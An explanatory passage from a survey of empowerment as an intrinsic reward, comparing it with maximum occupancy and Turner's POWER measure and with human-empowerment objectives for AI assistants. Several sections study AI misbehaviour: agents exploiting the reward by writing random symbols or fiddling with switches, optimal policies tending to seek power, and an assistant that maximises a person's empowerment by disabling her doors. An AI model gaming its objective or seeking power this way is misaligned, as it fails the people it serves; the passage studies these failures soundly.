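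Tests of both versions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, used ten runs per method. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The single policy also sped up early learning for a four-legged robot, and the bonus helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. But neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that already encourages varied actions. The main graphs show the best average reward so far, which can never go down, so they can't show whether an agent later got worse.

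The results were mixed partly because the two rewards can conflict. In the two-room world, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the goal had low empowerment and an agent with a large enough β would avoid it.

There is a standard way to prevent such conflicts, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Instead of E(s′), the bonus at each step is γE(s′) − E(s). Over a long run, the discounted bonuses add up to

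[γE(s₁) − E(s₀)] + γ[γE(s₂) − E(s₁)] + γ²[γE(s₃) − E(s₂)] + … = −E(s₀)

because everything else cancels. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The cancellation requires a fixed score for each state, so it is only approximate while the estimates are still changing.

Empowerment might be most useful when the task gives almost no feedback. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested this in small grid worlds where the agent earned a reward only on completing the whole task. One agent had no extra reward. A second earned a bonus for unfamiliar observations. The third earned a bonus when knowing its action made the next observation easier to predict. This bonus is related to empowerment but involves no search for a probing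 distribution. The table gives the average number of time steps each agent took to reach the point of solving the task reliably.

| Task | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment-inspired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Use a key to reach a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

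Each figure is an average of ten runs, and a run that never succeeded counts as 10 million steps. The result for the three rooms is convincing because the empowerment-inspired bonus made learning about ten times as fast, though learning was even faster with the novelty bonus. There was no clear benefit in the second task.

In the third task, the advantage over the agent without a bonus is doubtful. Massari and colleagues report a p-value of 0.041, but they used a one-sided test and chose its direction after looking at the graphs. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. The researchers call the results preliminary.

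Kobayashi's 2026 experiments change how the agent chooses actions but not its reward. At each move, the agent draws several possible actions from its policy and chooses one, favoring those with high one-step scores. A single setting controls the strength of this preference. In 50 runs on each of two simple tasks, a stronger preference generally helped a point reach a goal, but it made the agent worse at balancing a pole on a cart.

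Empowerment did well at balancing in the earlier work, where Jung and colleagues scored the options available after an action. Kobayashi instead scores an action by how distinctive its result is. A pole that already stands upright needs small corrections, which a preference for distinctive results discourages.

Results were mixed on three harder tasks with eight runs each. Always choosing the highest-scoring action worked best for a two-legged walker, while ignoring empowerment worked best for a four-legged robot. Drawing the strength of the preference at random for each episode worked best for a simulated cheetah and fairly well on the other two tasks. This suggests that the right amount of empowerment depends on the task, which makes it harder to use as a universal reward.

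### Learning skills instead of listing scripts

"Walk to the door" describes what a robot can do better than a fixed script such as "north, north, east", because the robot can adjust its steps on the way. *Skill discovery* replaces the script with a number or code Z that stands for a skill. The agent draws a value z and follows a policy π(a | s, z), which can react to what the agent observes. Training changes these policies until an observer can tell from the results which skill the agent was using.

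Three methods set the pattern for this work: *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), and *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS; Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2020).

| Method | What it maximises | Distribution over skills |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | I(Z; S_T \| s₀), the information between the skill and the final state, given the start | Learned, and may differ between starting states |
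| DIAYN | I(Z; S) + H(A \| S, Z), the information between the skill and the states visited, plus the variety of actions within each skill | Fixed in advance, with equal weights |
| DADS | I(Z; S′ \| S), the information between the skill and the next state, given the current state | Fixed in advance |

VIC is the closest to empowerment because it searches for the best distribution over its inputs. Its inputs are whole policies, so it is also a form of closed-loop empowerment. DIAYN trains a network q(z | s) to predict the skill from the current state. The agent's reward is log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), plus a bonus for varied actions. With eight equally likely skills, the reward before the bonus is 3 bits per step for a skill that the network always identifies with certainty, and 0 for one that it identifies no better than chance. DADS instead predicts the next state from the skill, and a program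 can use those predictions to plan a sequence of skills for a new task.

Fixing the distribution over skills can reduce the information below capacity. If three skills had the same outcomes as the three actions in the earlier worked example, equal weights would give 0.983 bits, while the best weights would give 1.087. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed the weights to avoid the self-sustaining error described earlier, which could otherwise leave the agent with only a few skills.

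The skill-discovery method DIAYN also differs from empowerment in what it measures. Its objective evaluates a whole set of learned behaviours and the states they visit, rather than giving each state its own capacity. Recognisable skills aren't necessarily useful. For example, a robot could learn eight ways of lying on the floor that a network could easily distinguish using the robot's joint angles.

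### Maximum occupancy

An agent that seeks empowerment may hardly use its options once it has them. The *maximum occupancy principle* instead rewards an agent for actually doing varied things. In the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use, the reward at each step is the entropy of the agent's choice of action plus β times the entropy of the next state:

H(A | s) + βH(S′ | s, A)

If β is 1, the sum is the joint entropy of the action and its result. Empowerment instead uses mutual information, which is H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, A). Randomness in the result of an action therefore counts in favour of a state under maximum occupancy and against it under empowerment. The lamp panels show this difference for a person who presses ON or OFF at random.

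| Panel | Empowerment | Occupancy reward, β = 0 | Occupancy reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wires cut | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 bits | 1 bit | 1.469 bits |
| Lamp flickers at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Under maximum occupancy, pressing buttons at random is worthwhile even if they do nothing. The agent mainly has reason to avoid states that leave it no choice of action, such as death, where only one action remains and the entropy is zero. If it always has k actions and β is 0, its best total is log₂ k / (1 − γ) in every state, so it has no reason to prefer one state to another.

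In their 2026 comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to 0 and gave each agent up to 30 units of energy. Every step used one unit, and food restored 15. The occupancy agent moved about widely when it had more than 15 units and headed more directly for food when its energy was lower. It visited both food sources often, whereas the empowerment agent stayed near one.

The occupancy agent's trips between the corners may be largely random movement rather than a sign that it explores better. All five actions are available everywhere until the agent dies, so while it has plenty of energy, it has little reason to choose one move over another. The comparison with the empowerment agent is also uneven, because that agent has a short horizon.

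The study's most precise figures compare the occupancy agent with an agent based on *active inference*, not empowerment. Active inference is a theory in which agents seek outcomes they prefer while reducing their uncertainty. The occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. Moreno-Bote also helped to develop maximum occupancy, so an independent comparison with equal planning horizons would be valuable.

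### Evidence from human play

If empowerment is a natural drive, people should seek it even when nobody pays them to. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle et al., 2023) examined this using data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to discover up to 720 objects. Some objects can't be combined any further, while others can be used in many combinations. The players' choices suggested that they tried to make objects they could use to create more objects, and that they also favoured combinations that were likely to work.

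This tendency disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects. Players apparently used their knowledge of the real world to guess which objects would be useful, so their sense of empowerment came from their beliefs.

The evidence that players have a drive for empowerment is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because discovering objects is the point of the game. A player who only wanted a high score would also look for objects that lead to more objects. Separating the two explanations would require a game where extra options don't help the player win. Brändle and colleagues' measure is also closer to a count of future objects than to channel capacity.

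A later study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a survival game with many things to collect and build. Empowerment and the variety of states visited were both consistently associated with how far people got in exploring. This fits the earlier finding, but someone who gets further in such a game also gains more tools and options, so we can't tell from the association whether they were seeking those options.

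### Where the agents get stuck

The walker who stops in the middle of her room is doing what earns the reward. Empowerment is high where an agent can reach many different states, even if those states are all in a small area. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares the result to an addictive game. An agent may keep playing with a switch that has many settings, because the switch responds reliably and there is always something else to do with it.

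Another of the paper's examples is a robot with a notebook. If the robot's observations include the page, writing random symbols is a good way to earn reward. Ten letters from an alphabet of 26 carry 47 bits, compared with 5.36 bits for the walker who can reach 41 squares. Similarly, if two agents can message each other, each can earn reward by sending random messages to which the other responds predictably, even if the messages mean nothing. No task needs these options, but the formula counts them the same way as useful ones unless somebody leaves the notebook or the messages out of the observation.

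The paper suggests making such behaviour unsustainable. Every action could use energy, and an agent low on energy could have noisy motors or fewer available actions. Its empowerment would then fall unless it left to recharge. Other agents might also disturb its favourite spot or compete for it, though they might instead settle down with their own toys. The paper proposes an experiment with limited energy but doesn't report one.

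Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's comparison offers some indirect evidence about energy limits, because their empowerment agent could starve. It learned to stay near food, even in a version where visiting a food source could use it up, but it didn't learn to travel between the two sources. Energy limits may therefore just make an agent stay near the closest charger instead of the object that gives it the most empowerment. Whoever places the chargers would also strongly influence where the agent goes.

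A short horizon causes a different problem, as it did in the corridor that led to a hall. An agent usually misses what Jung and colleagues call "gateways", places that open up new possibilities, when they lie beyond its horizon. Holding each action for longer extends the horizon with little extra computation, but it rules out scripts that need quick changes. Jung and colleagues also point to earlier work by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, who pruned and compressed the scripts in discrete worlds and so looked more than ten times as far ahead with a similar amount of computation.

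Planning with a discounted sum also helps if the agent has already found the gateway or its model can predict what lies behind it. Otherwise, the agent needs a separate reason to explore, such as the uncertainty bonus that Jung and colleagues added to their scores. Leibfried and colleagues suggest changing the balance between empowerment and the task's reward during training. The agent could then seek options while it knows little about the task and give them up when the task requires it.

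## Comparing empowerment with POWER

POWER and empowerment start from the same idea, that an agent with more options has more power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, and someone who is tied up has little power because she can pursue hardly any. Turner told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that ordinary language supports this view, since the French word *pouvoir* means both "power" and "to be able to". Salge and colleagues appeal to much the same intuition when they say they would rather own a corkscrew than not. But empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can choose among, whereas POWER measures how much reward the agent could get from them.

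### The definition

The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a reward function R from a chosen distribution. It gives every state a reward.
2. Find the optimal value V\*(s, γ), which is the largest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … that any policy can earn from s.
3. Subtract R(s), the reward for the present state. The agent is already there, so it has no control over this reward.
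4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. The weights on the remaining rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and their sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. After this step they add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of future rewards in which earlier ones count for more.
5. Average the result over all the reward functions in the distribution.

Turner and colleagues work through three small cases whose states we can picture as rooms. Each room has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In the first case, a person is locked in a room. In the second, she can stay there or visit a second room, which she has to leave after one step. In the third, she can stay in either room for as long as she likes.

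| Case | Empowerment | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One locked room | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| Second room open for visits only | 1 bit | 0.588 |
| Free to stay in either room | 1 bit | 0.667 |

With one room, she gets that room's reward, which is 0.5 on average. If she can stay in either room, she picks the better one, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. If the second room is open only for visits, she can be there at most every other step, so her POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). If we count only where she ends up, her empowerment is the same in the last two cases, because she can arrange to be in either room after any number of steps.

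These figures depend on the reward distribution, and a distribution that rewards only the locked room would give that room the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove a result that covers many distributions. Suppose state A's possible futures include a copy of every useful future from state B, with the states relabelled. Swapping which states get which rewards turns any bounded reward distribution into a set of new ones. At least as many of these give A more POWER than B as give B more than A.

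Agents won't necessarily move to states with high POWER. Turner's example on AXRP is someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. She could spend a step upgrading her device to reach that place too, which would increase her power a little, but for most destinations she would do better to leave at once. In a similar example in the paper, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is better for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

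### Choosing among certain outcomes

The two measures give the same ranking when an agent makes a single choice that determines which of k permanent end states it reaches, because both increase with k. The agent has log₂ k bits of empowerment at any horizon. If the rewards are again independent and uniform from 0 to 1, its POWER is the average of the largest of k draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so the average is k/(k + 1).

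| End states (k) | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.889 |

Both measures put the four rows in the same order, and we can convert one into the other with POWER = 1/(1 + 2^(−E)), where E is the empowerment in bits. But every doubling of k adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER grows by less each time and can never exceed 1. An eighth option, for example, is rarely much better than the best of the other seven. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that POWER is at most the expected reward of the best state in the whole world, which an agent attains if it can move to any state in one step and stay there.

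POWER levels off as options increase and empowerment doesn't, so the two measures can rank choices differently. Suppose an agent can keep four options or accept even odds of having 32 or one. The gamble raises its average empowerment from 2 to 2.5 bits but lowers its average POWER from 0.80 to 0.73. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment is strictly only a "pseudo-utility", because it isn't "certainty-equivalent" (roughly, its average over a gamble doesn't measure what the gamble is worth). They add that researchers nearly always use it as a utility anyway, without noticeable harm.

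The measures also differ for an agent with no choices, which has zero empowerment but a POWER of 0.5. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER mixes up control and luck, because a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER. This is a problem if the reward distribution favours some states over others. If all the rewards come independently from the same distribution, every state without choices has a POWER equal to the average reward. We can then subtract this average to get a score that is zero when the agent has no influence.

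Neither measure depends on whether the agent can find its options. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They imagine an agent with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The second state has more POWER (0.75 versus 0.667 with uniform rewards) and more empowerment (1.58 bits versus 1). But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two actions that lead to the third and fourth end states, so in practice the first state gives it more choice.

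Turner and colleagues address this by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows, which lowers the second state's POWER to 0.5. Calculating empowerment from the agent's own beliefs makes a similar correction, since an agent that knows of only one outcome there has zero bits of empowerment.

### When noise reverses the order

When actions can fail, empowerment and POWER may rank two states differently. Suppose an agent in state A can choose between two permanent end states and always reaches the one it chooses. In state B it can choose among three, but each action reaches its target only 85% of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other two, with equal probability.

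A has 1 bit of empowerment and a POWER of 0.667. In B, no action is better than another at getting information through, so the probing distribution gives all three equal weight and the end states are equally likely. This gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty about the outcome. Someone who knows the action is still uncertain by

0.85 log₂(1/0.85) + 2 × 0.075 log₂(1/0.075) = 0.760 bits

which leaves 0.825 bits of empowerment, less than in A.

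To find B's POWER, we need the average rewards of the best, middle and worst of three end states, which are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An agent that aims for the best one can expect

0.85 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.5 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.694

which is more than in A. The next table shows what happens in B at other success rates.

| Success rate in B | Empowerment of B (A has 1 bit) | POWER of B (A has 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
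| 100% | 1.585 bits | 0.750 |
| 95% | 1.249 bits | 0.731 |
| 90% | 1.016 bits | 0.713 |
| 85% | 0.825 bits | 0.694 |
| 80% | 0.663 bits | 0.675 |
| 75% | 0.524 bits | 0.656 |

B's empowerment falls below A's when the success rate drops to about 89.6%, but its POWER stays above A's until the rate reaches 77.8%. Between those two rates, the measures rank A and B differently.

The two measures disagree because noise reduces information faster than it reduces expected reward. With an 85% success rate, B has lost 48% of its empowerment, but its POWER has lost only 22.5% of the amount by which it exceeded 0.5, the score for having no choice. Information falls fastest when errors are still rare. A failure rate of just 1% removes nearly 6% of B's empowerment, because the result no longer identifies the action with certainty. The loss of expected reward is proportional to the failure rate, and it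 is limited because a failed attempt still leads to one of the other two end states, whose average reward is 0.375, half that of the best one.

It isn't obvious which ranking is right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that capacity gets its practical meaning from coding over many uses of a channel, where a sender can correct errors by repetition. An agent that settles in a permanent end state chooses only once, so B's 0.825 bits are hard to interpret as something the agent can do, whereas 0.694 is the reward it can expect.

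But POWER favours B only because failure loses fairly little reward when rewards are uniformly distributed. If each end state instead has a 10% chance of being worth nothing and is otherwise worth 1, A has a POWER of 0.990 and B has 0.977, which matches the order given by empowerment. When most end states are good, a third one adds little, and the main danger is being sent to a bad one by accident.

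### The horizon and the discount factor

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that POWER gives intuitive answers in cases where empowerment doesn't. They criticise the version of empowerment that Salge and colleagues describe, in which the agent carries out a sequence of n actions fixed in advance and makes one observation at the end. Their most general objection is that n is arbitrary and doesn't depend on how much the agent discounts the future.

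But POWER needs a number for the same purpose, the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent in one place can immediately choose between two permanent end states. In another place, it must first walk through three cells of a corridor, and then it can choose among eight. The first place has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. The second has 0 bits up to three steps and 3 bits from four steps on. The first place has a POWER of 0.667 whatever γ is, while the second has 0.549 if γ is 0.5 and 0.784 if γ is 0.9. So the second place ranks higher under empowerment once the horizon reaches four steps, and under POWER once γ exceeds about 0.75.

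The objection is stronger when the agent already has a discount factor γ, as agents in reinforcement learning usually do. Empowerment then adds a horizon n that may not fit γ. But if we want to measure how much a person can do, γ is no easier to choose than n. POWER does have the advantage of changing gradually, since it has no cut-off beyond which outcomes stop counting.

### A cycle with no long-run value

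We can't always avoid choosing n by letting it grow until the score settles. Turner and colleagues give an example where the score never settles, because it depends on whether n is odd or even. The same thing happens with a commuter who goes to one of two offices every morning and has to go home every evening. If she starts at home, she has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd, because she can end up at either office, and 0 bits when n is even, because she always ends up at home. The score keeps alternating however large n gets.

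Her POWER does converge as γ approaches 1. She spends half her time at the better office and half at home, so the limit is 7/12, or about 0.583. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER always has such a limit.

If rewards range from 0 to 1, POWER provably differs by at most 1 − γ between states that the agent can move between in one step. With a γ of 0.9, the commuter's POWER is 0.588 at home and 0.579 at an office. Her empowerment with a horizon of one step is 1 bit at home and 0 bits at an office, although she can't lose anything permanently by being in either place.

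The example shows that empowerment doesn't always have a natural long-run value. This is less of a problem in typical use, where the horizon is fixed and fairly short.

### Equal empowerment, unequal control

Turner and colleagues give an example of two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent "greater control over future state trajectories". The same problem arises for a traveller choosing between two countries for a holiday. In each country, she first takes a train or a ferry and then settles in the mountains or on the coast. In the first country, the train goes only to the mountains and the ferry only to the coast. In the second, she can reach either place by train or ferry.

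In both countries, she is on the train or the ferry after one step, and in the mountains or on the coast after two or more. Her empowerment is therefore 1 bit in both, whatever the horizon. But if she likes ferries and mountains, she can have both only in the second country. Empowerment doesn't reflect this difference because it measures her possibilities at one moment at a time, and at every moment she has as many in the first country as in the second.

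POWER adds up the rewards along the way, so it reflects the difference. With uniform rewards and a γ of 0.5, it is 0.617 in the first country and 0.667 in the second. The gap shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. With a γ of 0.9, POWER in the first country is 0.651, and as γ approaches 1 the two countries become equal, because the rewards on the journey become negligible compared with those in the place where she settles.

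### Counting whole trajectories

The natural reply is to count whole trajectories as outcomes. The traveller has two possible trajectories in the first country and four in the second, so her empowerment is 1 bit in the first and 2 bits in the second. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, writing that one could adjust empowerment for these cases, "perhaps" by using the capacity between actions and state trajectories. They still prefer POWER for decision problems with rewards, because its definition uses optimal value. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) repeats the comparison and the concession, and claims only that POWER "seems better".

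Researchers had already proposed such versions. Capdepuy's 2011 closed-loop definition, which Abel and colleagues take as their starting point, counts the whole sequence of observations. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017), by Stas Tiomkin and Naftali Tishby, uses the directed information from the agent's actions to the sequence of states and derives a recursion for calculating it step by step. But the criticism applied to most work at the time. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019), which proposes another trajectory-based measure, compares several earlier methods and finds that all except Tiomkin and Tishby's consider only final states or observations.

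Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same kind of definition as Capdepuy, over a fixed number of steps. Its value can't be lower than the open-loop value or the one based on end states, and it ranks the traveller's two countries correctly.

Nothing is random in her case, so reacting makes no difference and the improvement comes entirely from counting trajectories. Reacting matters once there is noise, as *Variational Intrinsic Control* shows in a grid world that can reset the agent. The longer the agent follows a fixed script from the open centre, the more likely it is to be reset. A calculation based on scripts therefore gives the centre a low score and a corridor in the corner the highest. If the agent can react, the centre's score keeps growing with the number of steps, and the agent prefers to stay there.

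We still have to choose a horizon when we count trajectories. The commuter gains one bit every two steps, so her total keeps growing as the horizon gets longer. Dividing by the number of steps would give her half a bit per step in the long run. But the traveller makes all her choices in the first two steps, so her average would shrink towards zero in both countries, and the difference between the countries would disappear.

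A long horizon also favours small choices that the agent can repeat. Over ten steps, the person who is free to stay in either of two rooms has 2¹⁰ possible trajectories, or 10 bits. That is slightly more than the 9.97 bits of someone who makes a single choice among a thousand permanent destinations. POWER is much higher for the destinations, at 0.999 against 0.667, and so is empowerment based on end states, at 9.97 bits against 1.

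POWER avoids this problem because variety alone does not raise it. Turner and colleagues call a way of behaving *dominated* if no reward function makes it strictly better than all the alternatives. Alternating between the two rooms is dominated, since a person who prefers one room does best by staying there. Only two of the 1,024 trajectories affect POWER, one for each room she might prefer.

Turner and colleagues suggest using the trajectories that *stationary* policies produce, which may work better than counting everything. A stationary policy always does the same thing in the same state. They don't spell out the calculation, but we can assume the agent chooses among these policies. The person with two rooms can then stay in the first, move to the second and stay there, or alternate forever. She has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, at any horizon of two steps or more, far below the 9.97 bits for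 the thousand destinations. The commuter has a steady 1 bit, because she always goes to the same office, and the traveller still has 1 bit in the first country and 2 in the second.

This version handles all of these examples, but it excludes flashing a message with a lamp, because a stationary policy can't do different things in the same state at different times. It also still counts dominated behaviour, such as alternating between the rooms.

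Both measures also depend on what counts as a state. In the online discussion *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (TurnTrout is Turner's username), another user considers a world where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. If the agent has the same number of actions everywhere and the rewards are independent and identically distributed, all the states it can reach at a given step have equal POWER. They also have equal empowerment, whether we count end states or trajectories. If the description of a state included every past movement, a prisoner who can shift her feet in five ways would score as high as a walker with five moves on an open grid.

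Turner replies that POWER doesn't require independent rewards. We could choose a distribution that gives the same reward to all histories that end in the same place, so that the prisoner's many ways of shifting her feet would no longer raise her POWER. To correct her empowerment, we would have to count all those histories as one outcome.

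## Whether high empowerment means that goals can be reached

A person with a lot of empowerment can choose among many outcomes, but she may not want any of them. POWER averages rewards, so it doesn't measure how likely she is to get a particular thing if she tries. Heitzig and Potham (2026) build a measure from these chances in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to use the measure as an objective, so that the systems increase people's power without guessing what each person wants.

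### Individual power

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the lamp is lit, and a *goal family* is a list of goals the person might have. For each goal g, her capability C_g(s) is the discounted probability that she would reach it from state s if she pursued it. It is 1 if s already belongs to g and 0 if everything ends before she gets there. Otherwise it is

C_g(s) = γ E[C_g(s′)]

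where the discount factor γ makes a goal count for slightly less if it takes longer to reach. Her *individual power* adds up the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

If she can reach any of k goals with certainty and without delay, she has log₂ k bits, which is also the empowerment of an agent that can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty. But her capabilities are calculated from a model of how she would really behave, including her mistakes, whereas the probing distribution used for empowerment does not depend on her behaviour.

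The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. One axiom requires a person's power to rise when some capability moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach. This means ζ must be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. The table compares the measures, in bits, for a person at the lamp panel. Her possible goals are light and dark, and there is no discount for delay.

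| Panel and person | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wires cut, lamp stays dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp flickers at random | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.848 | 0.696 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.119 | 0.485 | −0.029 |
| Always works, but she presses the wrong button 20% of the time | 1 | 0.678 | 0.356 |
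| Labels swapped, and she doesn't know | 1 | −∞ | −∞ |

With an exponent of 1, one certain goal counts as much as two goals with even odds each, so the dead lamp and the flickering lamp score the same. With an exponent of 2, the dead lamp scores higher because it is reliably dark. Some scores in the table are negative because they are calculated without a requirement of Heitzig and Potham's that every state belong to some goal. Heitzig and Potham also drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment.

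### When individual power is at least as large

Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's individual power is never below her empowerment if she makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a separate goal, the exponent is 1, and she always picks the action most likely to reach her goal.

The proof uses the upper bound from the section on estimation, which is the largest relative entropy between any action's results and a reference distribution. Heitzig and Potham build the reference by taking the best chance of reaching each outcome and dividing these chances by their total, Z. No action can then make an outcome more than Z times as likely as the reference does, so no relative entropy exceeds log₂ Z, which is the individual power of a rational person. In the three-action example, the best chances of x, y and z are 1, 1 and ½, so Z is 2.5. Individual power is therefore 1.32 bits, compared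 with 1.087 bits of empowerment.

The lamp panels show how the result fails without these conditions. If the exponent is 2 and the lamp is wrong 30% of the time, individual power is lower than empowerment. For exponents ζ above 1, Heitzig and Potham can prove only that individual power is at least empowerment minus (ζ − 1) times the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Their axioms rule out an exponent of 1, at which nothing would be subtracted. The result also fails when the person makes mistakes or misunderstands the panel, since her capabilities fall while the channel stays the same. And if light is her only possible goal, a perfect panel gives her one bit of empowerment but no individual power. For several steps in a row, they only conjecture that something similar holds for a suitable goal family.

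### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate the two measures in a way that allows for several steps and for mistakes. They suppose that a person pursues one of N goals, and that an observer who doesn't know which one watches what happens. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between her goal and the resulting trajectory, or how much the observer learns about the goal. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

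floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised directed information ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here means the closed-loop version, computed over whole trajectories. *Realised directed information* is the information that flows from the agent's actions to the trajectory under her actual behaviour, averaged over her possible goals.

Empowerment is a maximum over all policies. An agent's real behaviour is one of those policies, so it can't achieve more than that maximum.

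Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about her goal than her actions convey. The difference between the two quantities is the influence that her goal doesn't explain, such as slips and random exploration. The difference is zero if she always acts the same way for a given goal in a given situation.

The step to the floor depends on how often she succeeds. The observer can guess that her goal was whatever she ended up reaching. If this guess is wrong with probability e, the observer would need at most h(e) bits to learn whether it was right and, when it was wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) bits to learn which other goal she had. The trajectory must therefore have revealed at least

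log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

This argument is known as Fano's inequality. For the floor, e is 1 − 2^I/N, where I is individual power. With no discounting and an exponent of 1, e is her average chance of failure. Discounting and higher exponents lower the floor. If she does no better than random guessing, the floor is zero.

At the lamp panel, suppose she is equally likely to want light or dark. The figures are in bits.

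| Panel and person | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, she presses the right button | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Always works, she presses the wrong button 20% of the time | 0.278 | 0.278 | 1 | 1 |
| Always works, she presses ON whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Labels swapped, and she doesn't know | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

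The floor does not exceed empowerment, though individual power itself may. For the panel that is wrong 10% of the time, an individual power of 0.848 bits gives a floor of 0.531 bits.

Revelation can fall short because several goals lead to the same behaviour or because different behaviours lead to the same trajectory. If a hundred goals produce only two ways of behaving, for example, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal, even if those two always lead to different trajectories.

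The theorem assumes that the person, the robot and the observer can all see the full state, that the person's goal stays fixed for a limited number of steps, and that the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state. The floor also requires the goals to be equally likely beforehand and no trajectory to satisfy two of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues meet the second requirement by counting only the first goal that the person reaches, so passing through another goal on the way to the intended one counts as failure. If the success rates come from a model of the person, the floor applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

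This recent preprint includes an unusually frank statement of how it was produced. One author developed the questions and candidate results in a long exchange with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude then drafted the text, derived the results and wrote the code, while the author steered and revised. New instances of Claude and Google's Gemini searched for errors, and the human authors take full responsibility. The main proofs are short and rely on well-known inequalities, so a reader can check them by hand. Claude's role in deriving them is therefore less worrying than it would be for a long proof with new techniques.

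### A board of useless switches

The theorem guarantees that success produces information, but it doesn't guarantee the converse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which controls respond to a person. Suppose the person is in a hallway with four rooms and wants to get into one of them. There are also seven switches, which nobody cares about. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait.

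If the robot makes the switches work and blocks the doors, she has eight distinguishable choices at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories. If it makes the doors work and disables the switches, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hallway, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories.

| | Switches respond | Doors respond |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
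| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching her goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximises her empowerment would leave her in the hallway with the switches. With ten steps, the switches would score 30 bits and the doors 5.36. The switches still score higher if only end states count, because in three steps she can reach 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits) but only five places (2.32 bits). She could use the switches to signal which room she wants, but that would reveal at most two bits and still wouldn't open a door.

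In the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) constructs similar cases in which an agent has to discover a hidden fact. For any number of bits, there is a world where maximising empowerment leads the agent to manipulate something it can set freely and leave the fact undiscovered. In his everyday example, a robot controls a light switch but never finds out whether a latch is open.

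The switch example assumes that nobody cares about the switches. If they controlled the heating in seven rooms, 9 bits might reasonably describe something valuable. But most environments contain far more detail than people care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. So an assistant with enough control over an environment can usually find something like the switches.

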